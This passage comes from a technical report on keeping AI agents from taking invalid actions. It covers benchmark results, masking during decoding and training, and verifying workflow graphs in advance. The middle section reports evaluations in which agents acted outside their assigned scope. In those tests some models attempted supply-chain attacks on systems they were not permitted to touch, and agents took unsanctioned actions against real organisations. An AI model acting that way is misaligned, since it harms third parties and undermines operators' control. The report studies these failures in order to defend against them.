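| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DSH | 38.9% | 100% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 37.3% | 97.5% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 66.9% | 97.7% | 62.9% |

The first column excludes runs in which the agent never acted, which matters for GLM-5.2. It acted early in 66% of all single-action runs under ZCode and 29% under the general-purpose scaffold, but the share of runs in which it never acted rose from 1% to 37%, so its overall failure rate barely changed.

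The agents never saw the list of required facts, so part of the early-action rate may reflect a disagreement about how much checking is enough. A shop that wrote its requirements into the prompt might see fewer early refunds. But not knowing the requirements can't explain all the early actions. On a separate set of cases, the same models judged whether a proposed action should go ahead, and all five scored above 91% in their makers' scaffolds. Three of the combinations also judged the same cases they had to carry out. Each judged at least 95% of them correctly but completed at most 52% correctly.

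In a further experiment with 43 cases and three models, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. The agents still acted in 47% to 53% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily before acting. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. But when the requester claimed that the missing record had already been checked and was fine, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases.

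### Skipped steps and steps in the wrong order

Agents can also go wrong in tasks with several actions because a later action may depend on the result of an earlier one. For example, an agent that must refund a charge and then quote the refund number to the customer can't send the message until the refund has returned that number. SafeActBench has 264 such cases. The agents reached an action with some requirement unmet in 12% to 80% of runs when the actions formed a simple chain, and in 24% to 61% when the dependencies branched. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did so in 36% and 24% of runs, respectively.

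In May 2026, *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues) audited a system closer to industrial use. Four specialised agents answered questions about equipment such as chillers by fetching sensor readings, identifying failure modes, analysing trends and drafting work orders. The audit covered 225 runs on 42 questions with six unnamed model configurations. Reviewers who had not seen an automated judge's verdicts found at least one "hallucination" in 153 of the 224 runs with complete labels, or 68.3%. The rate ranged from 52.4% to 81.0% across models.

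The paper's 68.3% counts any thought, action or claim that the evidence, the task or the agent's role does not support, so it is not a rate of invalid actions. In one run, every tool call was valid, but the agent that wrote the summary reported anomalies even though the anomaly-detection tool had returned nothing.

The error category closest to taking actions in a forbidden order is "procedural", which covers skipped, reordered and fabricated steps, as well as false claims to have completed a step. Reviewers found procedural errors in 95 of the 224 runs (42%). They located 57 of these errors in actions, so by their count at most about a quarter of runs contained a procedurally invalid action. They also found "scope" errors, in which an agent did or claimed something that was another agent's job, in 48 runs (21%). The reviewers and the automated judge agreed only moderately, and the judge's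 instructions defined scope differently, as answering a different question or changing the target of the task.

### Actions outside the assigned scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether agents stay within the scope of their permission. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models simulated security exercises that named the systems they were allowed to attack. In each exercise, earlier attempts all appeared to have failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every tool call, so the agents could not reach any real system. A language model wrote the 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times, with a limit of 200 turns.

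The most serious invalid action was an attempt to plant harmful code in a software project outside the permitted systems. GPT-6 Astra attempted this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios.

These rates don't measure how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The researchers told the model that wrote the scenarios what was likely to bring it out, and they switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to try to block it. Astra's output also often included remarks that parts of its environment looked simulated, which may have made attacks more likely. But some runs reached their limit while an attack was still under way, so a longer test might have found higher rates.

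Incomplete instructions account for part of the result. The standard instructions listed the permitted networks without saying that everything else was forbidden. Adding a sentence that said so cut the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 on the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope. With the original instructions, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on those scenarios. The reply was always an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs.

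Agents have also exceeded their permitted scope in the real world. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks and reports that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the agents had live internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions. The instructions again identified the permitted networks but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

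### Will better models make constraints unnecessary?

Better models make fewer errors of some kinds. GPT-4o scored 61% on retail tasks, while the leading models of early 2026 scored more than 80%, a large improvement in following a company's rules. If all invalid actions came from confusion, more capable models would steadily remove the need for constraints.

In the scope results, by contrast, each newer OpenAI model attacked out-of-scope targets more often, and capability rose over the same releases. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Some of the rise in out-of-scope attacks may reflect skill, since a weaker model can start the same attack and get stuck. That should still concern an operator,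 because a more skilled agent can complete more of the invalid actions it attempts.

OpenAI's own testing showed the opposite trend. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated an earlier incident with OpenAI's agents, said such sudden drops to about zero suggested "whack-a-mole", with developers covering up specific problems without fixing the underlying cause.

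Both sets of results can be accurate, because training can remove the failures a developer looks for while leaving others that appear under different conditions. Three models from one company can't establish a general rule, and a future model might stay in scope in both kinds of test. For now, greater capability is a poor reason to remove restrictions on scope. Souly and colleagues conclude that defences outside the model, such as isolation and monitoring, are becoming more important.

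### What a test without failures can establish

Suppose an agent takes an invalid action with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent takes no invalid actions in $n$ trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of invalid actions is at most about $3/n$, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean trials the rate could still be 1%, and after 3,000 it could still be 0.1%. No finite number of trials can prove that the rate is zero.

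For example, the success rates that Lin and colleagues report imply that Claude Opus 5's perfect score in the earlier table covers 237 runs in which the agent acted with complete evidence. Its true error rate could still be as high as 3/237, or about 1.3%. At that rate, a shop that issued 1,000 refunds a day would get about 13 of them wrong.

Even 1.3% is too optimistic, because the 237 runs cover only between 79 and 131 different cases. Agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so a repeat adds less information than a new case. If each case is counted once, the bound is between 2.3% and 3.8%.

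The bound also assumes that the test detects every invalid action. If it detects only a fraction $d$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(nd)$. Mohammadi's eight-rule checker detected two thirds of the planted faults. At that detection rate, 300 trials with no detected invalid actions would give an upper bound of 1.5%.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. The refund agent discussed earlier has a 0.55 probability of giving a premature refund when a customer claims that a staff member has already approved it. If one customer in 1,000 makes this claim and the agent never errs otherwise, its overall error rate is 0.055%, and it has an 85% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If word spreads and one customer in ten makes the claim, the rate rises to 5.5%, more than five times the bound that the test seemed to establish. OpenAI's 0% and AISI's 29.2%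 for the same model may differ for a similar reason, since the two tests put it in different situations.

Confirming a very low rate takes a lot of testing. To show that $\varepsilon$ is below one in a million per step, the shop would need about three million steps without an invalid action, or roughly two years of its traffic. It would have to start counting again if it changed the model or the prompt.

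## How does masking remove invalid actions, and what does it do to the choices left?

Masking can reduce an agent's probability of taking an invalid action to zero, because the agent then chooses only among the options that the rules allow. Testing alone can't prove that this probability is zero. However, masking prevents only violations of the rules that the mask contains. It also shifts probability among the valid sequences, sometimes heavily. If the mask leaves out a valid option, such as declining to act, the agent can't choose it.

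### Masking a tool call token by token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied masking to tool calls in *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode*, using a system called ToolDec. It tracks each call with a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and a table of the tokens each state allows and the state each token leads to. ToolDec builds the table automatically from the tools' machine-readable documentation. Here is how it would work for the refund agent, with the tokens simplified.

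1. The machine starts in a state that allows only the beginnings of the four tool names.
2. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software replaces the scores of all forbidden tokens with minus infinity.
3. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, softmax gives the forbidden tokens a probability of zero, and the allowed tokens keep their original proportions.
4. The software samples a token, say `check`, and the machine moves to a state that allows only `_eligibility`.
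5. The loop continues through the argument's name and value, where an order number allows only digits and a closing quotation mark, until the machine reaches a state that marks a complete call.

ToolDec zeroes the probabilities of invalid tokens after softmax and then rescales the rest, as truncation does, which gives the same result as masking the logits before softmax. Its finite-state machine lets the model skip only optional arguments. ToolDec can compute the allowed tokens for every state in advance, so it adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed to run the model.

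Zhang and colleagues tested ToolDec on tasks that use thousands of public web services. Without ToolDec, Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, made syntax errors in 92.5% to 100% of tasks and completed none. With ToolDec, it made no syntax errors and reached an answer in 26% to 50.5% of tasks. ToolLLM, which was trained on the format these tasks use, made syntax errors in 21% to 49% of tasks without the mask and none with it. GPT-4 made syntax errors in only 2% to 5% of tasks without a mask, so a leading model of 2026 would probably gain much less than Mistral.

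Calls with valid syntax can still be wrong. On a set of arithmetic problems, ToolDec cut LLaMA's syntax error rate from 27.9% to zero, but the share of correct answers rose only from 6% to 13.2%.

### Masks during training

Developers of game-playing agents used masks before language-model agents became common. Their agents learn by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely and others less likely. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares masking with letting the agent try invalid actions and penalising it for them.

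Their agent harvested resources in a simple strategy game. Each command required it to pick a square containing a unit it could move, and usually only two squares did. A random pick was valid one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. The table shows the average reward per game after training. The penalty column gives the best result from four penalty sizes, including zero.

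| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Trained with a mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Masking worked equally well on every map, but penalizing invalid actions worked only on the smallest map, and only when the penalty was the right size. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent earned the full 40 points on that map. With a penalty of 1, it learned to avoid invalid units but never harvested anything. On the larger maps, agents trained with penalties rarely found enough reward to learn from.

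The mask in this experiment covered only which unit acts and which unit it attacks, so the agent could still choose invalid values for other parts of a command. Huang and Ontañón replaced the scores of forbidden actions with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, instead of minus infinity. In ordinary computer arithmetic, the resulting probability still rounds to zero, but a value such as −20 would leave forbidden actions a small chance of being chosen.

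Masking also changes what the agent learns from each action. Suppose four actions are equally likely and the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the first. Ordinary training adjusts their scores in the proportions 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask forbids the third action, the proportions become 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so training doesn't change the forbidden action's score. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct update for the masked policy.

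*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* explains why leaving that score alone is so useful. An agent in a corridor gains nothing by trying to descend, so unmasked training lowers the score for descending. The agent uses the same network everywhere, and the change also lowers the score at a staircase it has not yet reached, the one place where descending is valid. If $K_T$ is the total downward push that reaches the staircase over $T$ updates, and the agent started with $n$ equally likely actions, then

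$$\pi_T(\text{descend} \mid \text{staircase}) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

The theorem assumes that invalid actions are always worse than at least one valid action, and that the network represents the staircase and the corridor in overlapping ways. It also assumes this representation stays fixed, though in practice it changes during training.

In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability that unmasked agents would descend at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, while masked agents kept it between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agents eventually recovered, and in the strongest design they finished with an average score of 43.9, against 45.6 with masking, so the lack of masking mainly slowed training. The effect may be smaller for language models because they start from extensive training on text, although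 they too use the same parameters in every situation.

An agent trained with a mask may never learn the rules itself. When Huang and Ontañón removed their mask after training, the agent picked squares without a valid unit 64 to 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. In Craftax, the masked agents' score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without the true mask. Training the network to also predict which actions are valid, and using those predictions as a mask, raised the score to 43.2. The predictions were 99% accurate, which doesn't guarantee an $\varepsilon$ of zero.

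### The closest policy at a single step

Masking a single step changes the policy as little as possible, in a precise sense. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new policy $q$ is from the original policy $\pi$:

$$D(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a q(a) \ln \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The divergence between two policies is zero only when they are identical. In *NaviAgent*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that among all policies that choose only from an allowed set $A$, the masked and rescaled policy alone has the smallest divergence from the original.

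The proof takes only a few lines. Let $Z$ be the total probability that the original policy gives to $A$, and let $\pi_A$ be the masked policy. For every allowed action, $\pi(a) = Z\,\pi_A(a)$. Substituting this into the definition gives, for any $q$ that stays within $A$,

$$D(q \,\|\, \pi) = D(q \,\|\, \pi_A) - \ln Z$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $q = \pi_A$. The smallest possible divergence is therefore $-\ln Z$, which depends only on how much probability the mask leaves in place. (With the two policies swapped, the divergence would be infinite for every $q$ that rules out something the original policy might do, so that version can't rank the candidates.)

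For the refund agent's ordinary request, masking a premature refund, which had a probability of 0.02, raises the probability of an eligibility check from 0.95 to about 0.969 and that of asking for a photograph from 0.03 to about 0.031, a divergence of 0.02. Making the agent always check eligibility would also be valid, but the divergence would be 0.05. When the customer claims that a staff member has already approved the refund, $Z$ is only 0.45. The masked policy is still the closest one that obeys the rule, but it now checks with probability 0.89 and asks for a photograph with probability 0.11, and its divergence from the original policy is 0.80.

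Staying close to the original distribution is useful only if that distribution ranked the valid actions sensibly. If a model puts 55% of its probability on an immediate refund, masking that action only scales up the probabilities of its second and third choices, which the model computed without being told that refunds were unavailable. The theorem also takes the list of allowed actions as given and covers one step at a time. It does not apply if $Z$ is zero, because no probability is left to rescale.

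### Why masking each step distorts whole sequences

Staying as close as possible to the model's distribution at each step does not give the closest distribution over complete sequences. Suppose a model first chooses $a$ with probability 0.9 or $b$ with probability 0.1. After $a$, 10% of its probability falls on valid continuations, and after $b$, 90% does. The mask allows both first choices because each can lead to a valid sequence, then removes the invalid continuations at the second step.

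| First choice | Model's probability | Valid continuation | Both together | Correct share | Share under step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 50% | 90% |
| $b$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 50% | 10% |

The correct share is the one we would get by running the unrestricted model many times and discarding the invalid results. Of every 100 runs, about nine would start with $a$ and be valid, and another nine would start with $b$ and be valid. Masking instead makes every run that starts with $a$ valid, including the 81 that would otherwise have been invalid.

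To get the correct shares step by step, we have to adjust each option's probability for what would follow it. If $h(x)$ is the chance that the unrestricted model would finish validly after choosing $x$, the correct probability of $x$ is proportional to $p(x)\,h(x)$. Step-by-step masking, which researchers call local masking, treats $h(x)$ as 1 whenever it is above zero. Over the whole sequence, the KL divergence from the original model is 1.71 for correct conditioning and 2.08 for local masking, even though local masking stays as close as possible to the original model at each step.

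Both methods remove all invalid sequences in this example, so a designer who cares only about validity can ignore the difference. The difference matters more if the agent samples several answers and takes the most common one, because under local masking $a$ would win nearly every vote when it should tie. Local masking can also lower quality. After $a$, it forces a continuation to which the model assigned only a 10% probability, and that probability may be low for good reason.

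*Stateful CARS* measured the distortion in a small customer-service workflow, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance was 0.742, compared with 0.4 in the example above, even though the mask used the state of the case to remove every action that was forbidden or certain to lead to failure. When three small Qwen models chose the actions, the distance ranged from 0.359 to 0.967 in the settings where valid runs were rarest.

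### Dead ends and token budgets

A sequence can become impossible to finish even if every step so far was allowed. The workflow in *Stateful CARS* limits the agent to six actions. To succeed, the agent must authenticate the customer, read the record and confirm who owns the order, then issue one refund and stop. That takes five actions, so the agent can take one extra. If it starts by reading the record three times, it needs four more actions but has three left. A mask that checks only whether reading is currently allowed would permit all three reads. Of the 5,461 sequences the agent could produce, 60 are valid.

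Limits on output length cause the same problem within a single tool call. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, give the example of a model that keeps opening braces in JSON, a common format for tool calls. Each brace is valid because the model could still close it later, but if the output reaches its limit first, the call is incomplete and so invalid. They believe that all widely used systems, including OpenAI's, mask locally and so can't guarantee a valid result within a given number of tokens.

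Their remedy, globally constrained decoding, also works backwards from the end. Suppose the output has $n$ tokens, with shorter answers padded to that length. The program first marks the states that count as complete at position $n$. It then marks every state at position $n-1$ from which one token leads to a marked state, and continues back to the start. During generation, the mask allows a token only if it leads to a marked state. For example, with three tokens left and two braces open, it blocks a third opening brace, because only two tokens would remain to close three braces.

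This removes dead ends but not the distortion, because it still treats likely and very unlikely valid endings alike. Dang and colleagues correct for that with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several partial outputs, called particles, side by side.

1. It extends each particle by one token, drawn from the masked distribution.
2. It weights each particle to correct for the difference between that distribution and the one it wants. Under local masking, the weight is the share of the model's probability that the mask left in place.
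3. It draws a new set of particles from the old set in proportion to the weights, so some particles disappear and others are duplicated.

With ten particles in the earlier example, we would expect nine to start with $a$ and one with $b$. At the second step, the nine get a weight of 0.1 each and the one gets 0.9, so the two groups have equal total weight, as they should. But there is a 35% chance that no particle starts with $b$, and reweighting can't add one. The method becomes exact only as the number of particles grows, and it needs fewer of them if the first choice already reflects what is likely to follow.

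For that reason, the researchers also built a version that looks ahead. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, on two million samples from the language model. The simpler model lets a program add up the probabilities of all valid endings and use the totals to favour tokens that are likely to lead to a valid ending.

Dang and colleagues report that, on a set of function-calling tasks in JSON, local masking with four particles produced a valid format 95.26% of the time, while both new methods always did. Accuracy improved less. With sixteen particles, local masking made the correct call 69.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the version with the largest look-ahead model, which reached 70.5% with only four particles.

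Avoiding dead ends adds little generation time. Generation took 1.08 times as long as normal with local masking and 1.10 times as long with the global mask, while looking ahead took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long. Given these figures, most developers would want the global mask, but many would find looking ahead too slow for a gain of about two points.

### Exact sampling for agent histories

An agent's valid actions also depend on what its tools return. In the customer-service workflow, a refund is valid only if the ownership check shows that the order belongs to the customer. The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which generates complete runs and discards the invalid ones. It needs more attempts as valid runs become rarer. In this workflow about 0.3% of runs are valid, so it needs about 330 attempts for each valid run.

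*Stateful CARS* reduces the waste by recording dead ends. Each record pairs a situation, such as "authenticated, ownership unconfirmed, two actions left", with a continuation that can't lead to a valid run from there. The record applies whenever the agent reaches that situation, by whatever route.

1. The sampler fixes the list of known dead ends for the whole attempt.
2. For every history $h$ the agent could reach, it calculates $r(h)$, the probability that the unrestricted policy would avoid all the listed dead ends from there on.
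3. It chooses each action with the following probability, where $h'$ is the history after taking action $a$:

$$Q(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)\, r(h')}{r(h)}$$

4. It checks the finished run against the rules, and starts again if the run is invalid.
5. Between attempts, it adds any new dead ends that it has proved.

When we multiply these probabilities along a run, the $r$ in each numerator cancels the $r$ in the next step's denominator. This leaves the run's original probability divided by $r$ at the start. That starting $r$ is the same for every run that avoids the listed dead ends, so the relative probabilities of valid runs don't change.

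The list does not have to be complete. If, in the earlier example, it contains the invalid continuations after $a$ but not those after $b$, then $r$ is 0.1 after $a$, 1 after $b$ and 0.19 at the start. The sampler therefore picks $a$ with probability $0.09/0.19$, or 47.4%, and $b$ with probability 52.6%. One in ten of the runs starting with $b$ then fails the final check, which leaves 47.4% of all runs starting with $a$ and 47.4% starting with $b$. The surviving runs have the correct 50/50 split.

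A false entry deletes valid runs. When the description of the situation left out ownership, the sampler excluded every valid run. With a correct description, its calculated distribution matched the correct one almost to the limit of computer precision. In three other test workflows, the sampler produced between 799 and 1,190 valid runs in 2,500 attempts, while rejection sampling produced at most four.

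The method requires too much computation for most real agents. Calculating $r$ requires exploring almost every possible history, and in one test with three available actions, the number of histories nearly tripled with each additional step. *Stateful CARS* also reports no overall speed advantage over ordinary CARS, an existing method that associates each dead end with one exact history. Ordinary CARS needed about 6% fewer sampling steps. A small trial with a live agent on 15 retail tasks was inconclusive.

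Discarding an invalid run also doesn't undo its effects, such as an email the shop has sent or a refund it has issued. Exact sampling over whole runs therefore needs a simulator, or tools that have no lasting effect until the run has passed its checks. Sampling within a single tool call avoids the problem because the tool doesn't act until the call is complete.

### Masks that take away the option to decline

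A list of permitted tools can easily leave out the option of using none of them. If the refund agent's mask requires one of the four tool names at every step, the agent must call a tool even when a customer only asks about opening hours. It also can't end its loop, because the loop ends with a reply that contains no tool call.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied a less obvious version of this problem, in which the mask does include "None" but the model chooses it less often. Lee used 200 pairs of requests. In each pair the wording of the request was the same, but one version offered a suitable tool among its ten candidates and the other did not, so the correct answer was "None". Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered in English and Korean under three conditions:

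- free, with up to 256 tokens to answer and explain
- short, with no mask but a stop at the end of the first line
- constrained, with the same one-line limit and a mask that allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

The prompt was identical in all three conditions and told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. On requests where no tool applied, constrained answers were less accurate than free answers in four of the six combinations of model and language. The largest drop was 29.5 points, and no combination clearly improved. On requests that needed a tool, the constrained models did better in every combination. For example, the smallest model's accuracy in English was 16.5% with short answers and 43% with the mask.

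The middle condition, which stops output after one line but applies no mask, reveals two effects that can offset each other. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line cut accuracy on declining by 20 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the free and constrained conditions would have shown a difference of half a point. Of the 698 wrong answers that the mask turned into correct refusals, 545 had contained no readable answer, so most of its gain came from making the output legible.

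When the mask removed more than roughly half of the probability, larger amounts removed also went with larger losses of accuracy. Below that point, there was no clear relation. This fits the KL result, in which the smallest possible change to the policy grows as $Z$ shrinks. Lee tested only small models, and larger ones may decline more reliably under a mask, but no model can decline if the mask omits "None".

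A mask can also prevent all tool use. Lee describes an experiment by other researchers in which a JSON format stopped several open models from calling any tools. The models begin a tool call with a tag whose first character is an angle bracket, and the format's finite-state machine blocked that character in every state. A developer can catch both mistakes by checking that the mask accepts a sample of known valid outputs, including a plain refusal.

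### What strict formats cost in accuracy

Asking for a strict format can make a model's answers less accurate even when the format allows every correct answer. In measurements that Lee cites, telling a model to write JSON lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by about 1.6 more. The second figure includes the effect of making the model stop when the format is complete. These averages do not cover tool calls, where the format determines which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them.

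If the instruction causes most of the harm, one remedy is to drop it and let the mask enforce the format. ToolDec removes the syntax rules from the tool descriptions, which shortens them by more than half. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the rules back in the prompt added little once the mask was in place. They tested models from 2023 on tool-use tasks, so the result may not hold for the tasks behind the 3.9-point figure.

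Another remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only when it writes its answer. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on starting with an explanation and 30% on naming a tool immediately. A mask that allows only tool names at the start removes the 70% and rescales the remaining 30% to 100%, so the model has to pick a tool before working through the request. After an explanation, the model is likely to put most of its probability on one of the permitted names, so $Z$ is close to 1 and the mask changes little.

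ToolDec's finite-state machine can also allow the whole vocabulary while the model writes out its reasoning, and then restrict the tool name and arguments. Mistral-7B's improvement from zero came partly in this setting, so free reasoning and strict syntax can work together. Lee's experiment gives some indication of what happens without room to reason. Limiting answers to one line lowered the smallest model's score on declining in Korean by 20 points, but it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by at most half a point in either language. Part of the smallest model's drop probably came from answers that the limit cut off before the model named its choice.

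Neither experiment directly compared masking from the first token with masking after free reasoning. The results support letting the model reason first as a sensible default, especially for small models, but they don't show how much of the lost accuracy this recovers.

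## How can every path through a workflow be verified before it runs?

If people or a compiler fix a workflow's steps and branches in advance, a program can search all of its paths for violations before the agent starts. The model still fills in individual steps and may choose among the branches. The search covers every branch, so its result holds however likely the model is to choose each one. But the result depends on the workflow's graph including everything the agent can do, and it is easy to leave something out.

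### Writing the order of steps as code

A developer can write "always check eligibility before refunding" in the refund agent's prompt. *LLM-as-Code* (June 2026) argues that a prompt can't enforce the rule, because the model samples every decision about what to do next and so follows the rule only with some probability. If the developer writes the rule as an `if` statement in the program that calls the model, the programming language enforces it on every run.

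The paper illustrates this with an agent that must fetch eight web pages and summarise each one. A model running the loop might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, while a three-line loop in code fetches each page exactly once. The paper adds that as a list of rules grows, the first rules models fail to follow tend to be procedural ones, such as running a code checker before saving changes, because these require keeping track of which step comes next.

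The model still makes the decisions that need judgement. It writes the summaries and can pick the next stage from the options the program offers. For an open-ended task such as searching code for security flaws, the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping conditions, and the model decides what to do at each step. The paper accepts that research or brainstorming with no known structure may go better with the model in charge.

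Its main evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. An agent built this way on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 93.5% of browser tasks, 80% of tasks that span several applications and all operating-system tasks, using at most 15 steps for each. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7% with up to 100 steps. The paper's headline comparison, 86.8% overall against 80.4% for the best rival, is less informative because the rival's score probably covers other tasks as well, since no weighting of the three domains produces both figures. The paper also doesn't test the effect of moving the loop into code separately from the agent's other features.

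A developer can inspect the whole structure of a workflow before it runs only if its steps and branches are declared in advance, as in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Having code control the workflow does not guarantee this. In *LLM-as-Code*, a function may call other functions that contain their own model calls, so the call graph grows during the run. Each function enforces its own rules, but nobody can check the complete graph beforehand.

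### Searching the refund workflow for a violation

Suppose the shop declares a workflow with eight nodes. It begins at "start", looks up the order and checks eligibility, which leads to either "check passed" or "check failed". After "check passed" the workflow issues the refund, sends an email and ends. After "check failed" it goes straight to the email. The two outcomes need separate nodes because the shop allows a refund only after a successful eligibility check.

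We can turn the rule into a finite-state machine like ToolDec's, except that this one changes state as the workflow moves from node to node. It starts in the state "unchecked".

| Current state | After "check passed" | After a refund | After any other node |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchecked | checked | violation | unchecked |
| checked | checked | unchecked | checked |
| violation | violation | violation | violation |

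Each refund needs its own check. A program then explores the workflow and the automaton together.

1. It starts with the pair (start, unchecked).
2. For every edge that leaves the current node, it moves to the next node and updates the automaton's state.
3. It records each new pair and continues until it finds no more.
4. If a pair contains "violation", it reports the path that led there.

In symbols, if $\delta(q, u)$ is the automaton's next state when the workflow reaches node $u$ in state $q$, then every edge from $v$ to $u$ gives a move

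$$(v, q) \to (u, \delta(q, u))$$

For the shop's workflow, the program finds eight pairs, one for each node. None contains a violation, so no path through the workflow can issue a refund without a successful check.

Suppose a developer adds a shortcut for loyal customers that leads directly from the lookup to the refund. The program reaches the pair (refund, violation) and reports the path from "start" through the lookup to the refund. Ordinary testing would find this mistake only if a test included a loyal customer.

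The search always finishes, even when a workflow has a loop and therefore infinitely many paths, because eight nodes and three states give at most 24 pairs. It also can't miss a violation, because it follows every possible move from one pair to the next, including the moves that make up any forbidden path. Neither result depends on who drew the graph, so the search works equally well on a workflow that a model has proposed for a single task.

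A simpler test, which needs no automaton, is to delete "check passed" from the graph and see whether the refund is still reachable from the start. If it is, some path avoids the check. This test catches the loyalty shortcut, but it would miss an edge from the refund node back to itself, which a developer might add so that the agent can refund several orders in one conversation. The test would miss it because every path to the refund would still go through "check passed" once. The automaton catches the error because it returns to "unchecked" after the first refund.

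Both methods can raise false alarms because they follow every edge, even in combinations that never occur. For example, the search still reports the shortcut if it opens only for orders that staff have already checked.

### Agentproof

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the graph from workflows written in four common frameworks and runs searches of this kind. General-purpose verification tools could do the same, but the developer would first have to describe the workflow in a special language, which takes about 60 lines for an email-sorting workflow with eight nodes.

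Agentproof makes six structural checks:

- The start leads to every end point.
- Every step that the workflow can reach has a route to an end point.
- No step except an end point lacks a way out.
- Every edge that leaves a router carries a condition.
- Every tool step names its tools.
- The workflow contains a human step, if the operator requires one.

The last check is weak because it passes a workflow in which the refund bypasses the human approver. An optional version uses the deletion method, removing all the human steps and looking for a path to any tool the operator has marked as sensitive.

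Agentproof expresses rules about order in a small language with seven forms and compiles them into automata. The language can't directly express the shop's rule, because it has no operators that refer to the past and its "until" form doesn't allow "not". A rule can also easily miss its purpose. The sample rule "deploy approval" requires an approval after each software deployment and before the next one. But the automaton that Xavier and colleagues define for this form reports a violation only at a second unapproved deployment, so a workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval would pass.

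Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves. It found structural defects in five: two had dead ends, one looped forever, one had mislabelled branches and one had a tool step that named no tools. Ten lacked a human step, though some of those handled low-risk tasks and arguably didn't need one. In the email workflow, the agent drafted replies to normal-priority messages but never sent them, because nobody had connected the drafting step to the sending step. Since the researchers included such defects on purpose, the counts show that the tool can find them but not how common they are in practice.

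They also compared the automaton search with random execution, using 15 rules and 180 simulated runs. For the forbidden-tool and follow-up rules, the search found every violation that the runs exposed. It also found a missing human review that the runs had missed because none of them took the relevant path.

The structural checks are fast enough to be practical. They took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, and the real workflows had between 5 and 12 nodes.

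Even so, few platforms offer this kind of checking. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) compared ten platforms and found that four check nothing before deployment and only two, LangGraph and CrewAI, check how the agents connect to each other.

Flandre and colleagues' verifier applies twelve rules to workflows in which every message has a type, such as "observation" or "decision". These types let a rule forbid a moderation system from banning a user based on a complaint that no step has assessed. The researchers report that the verifier reliably detected violations in 48 flawed workflows and in 168 variants that changed the shape of the graph but kept its logic, for example by splitting one task between two agents.

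### Proving that each step has what it needs

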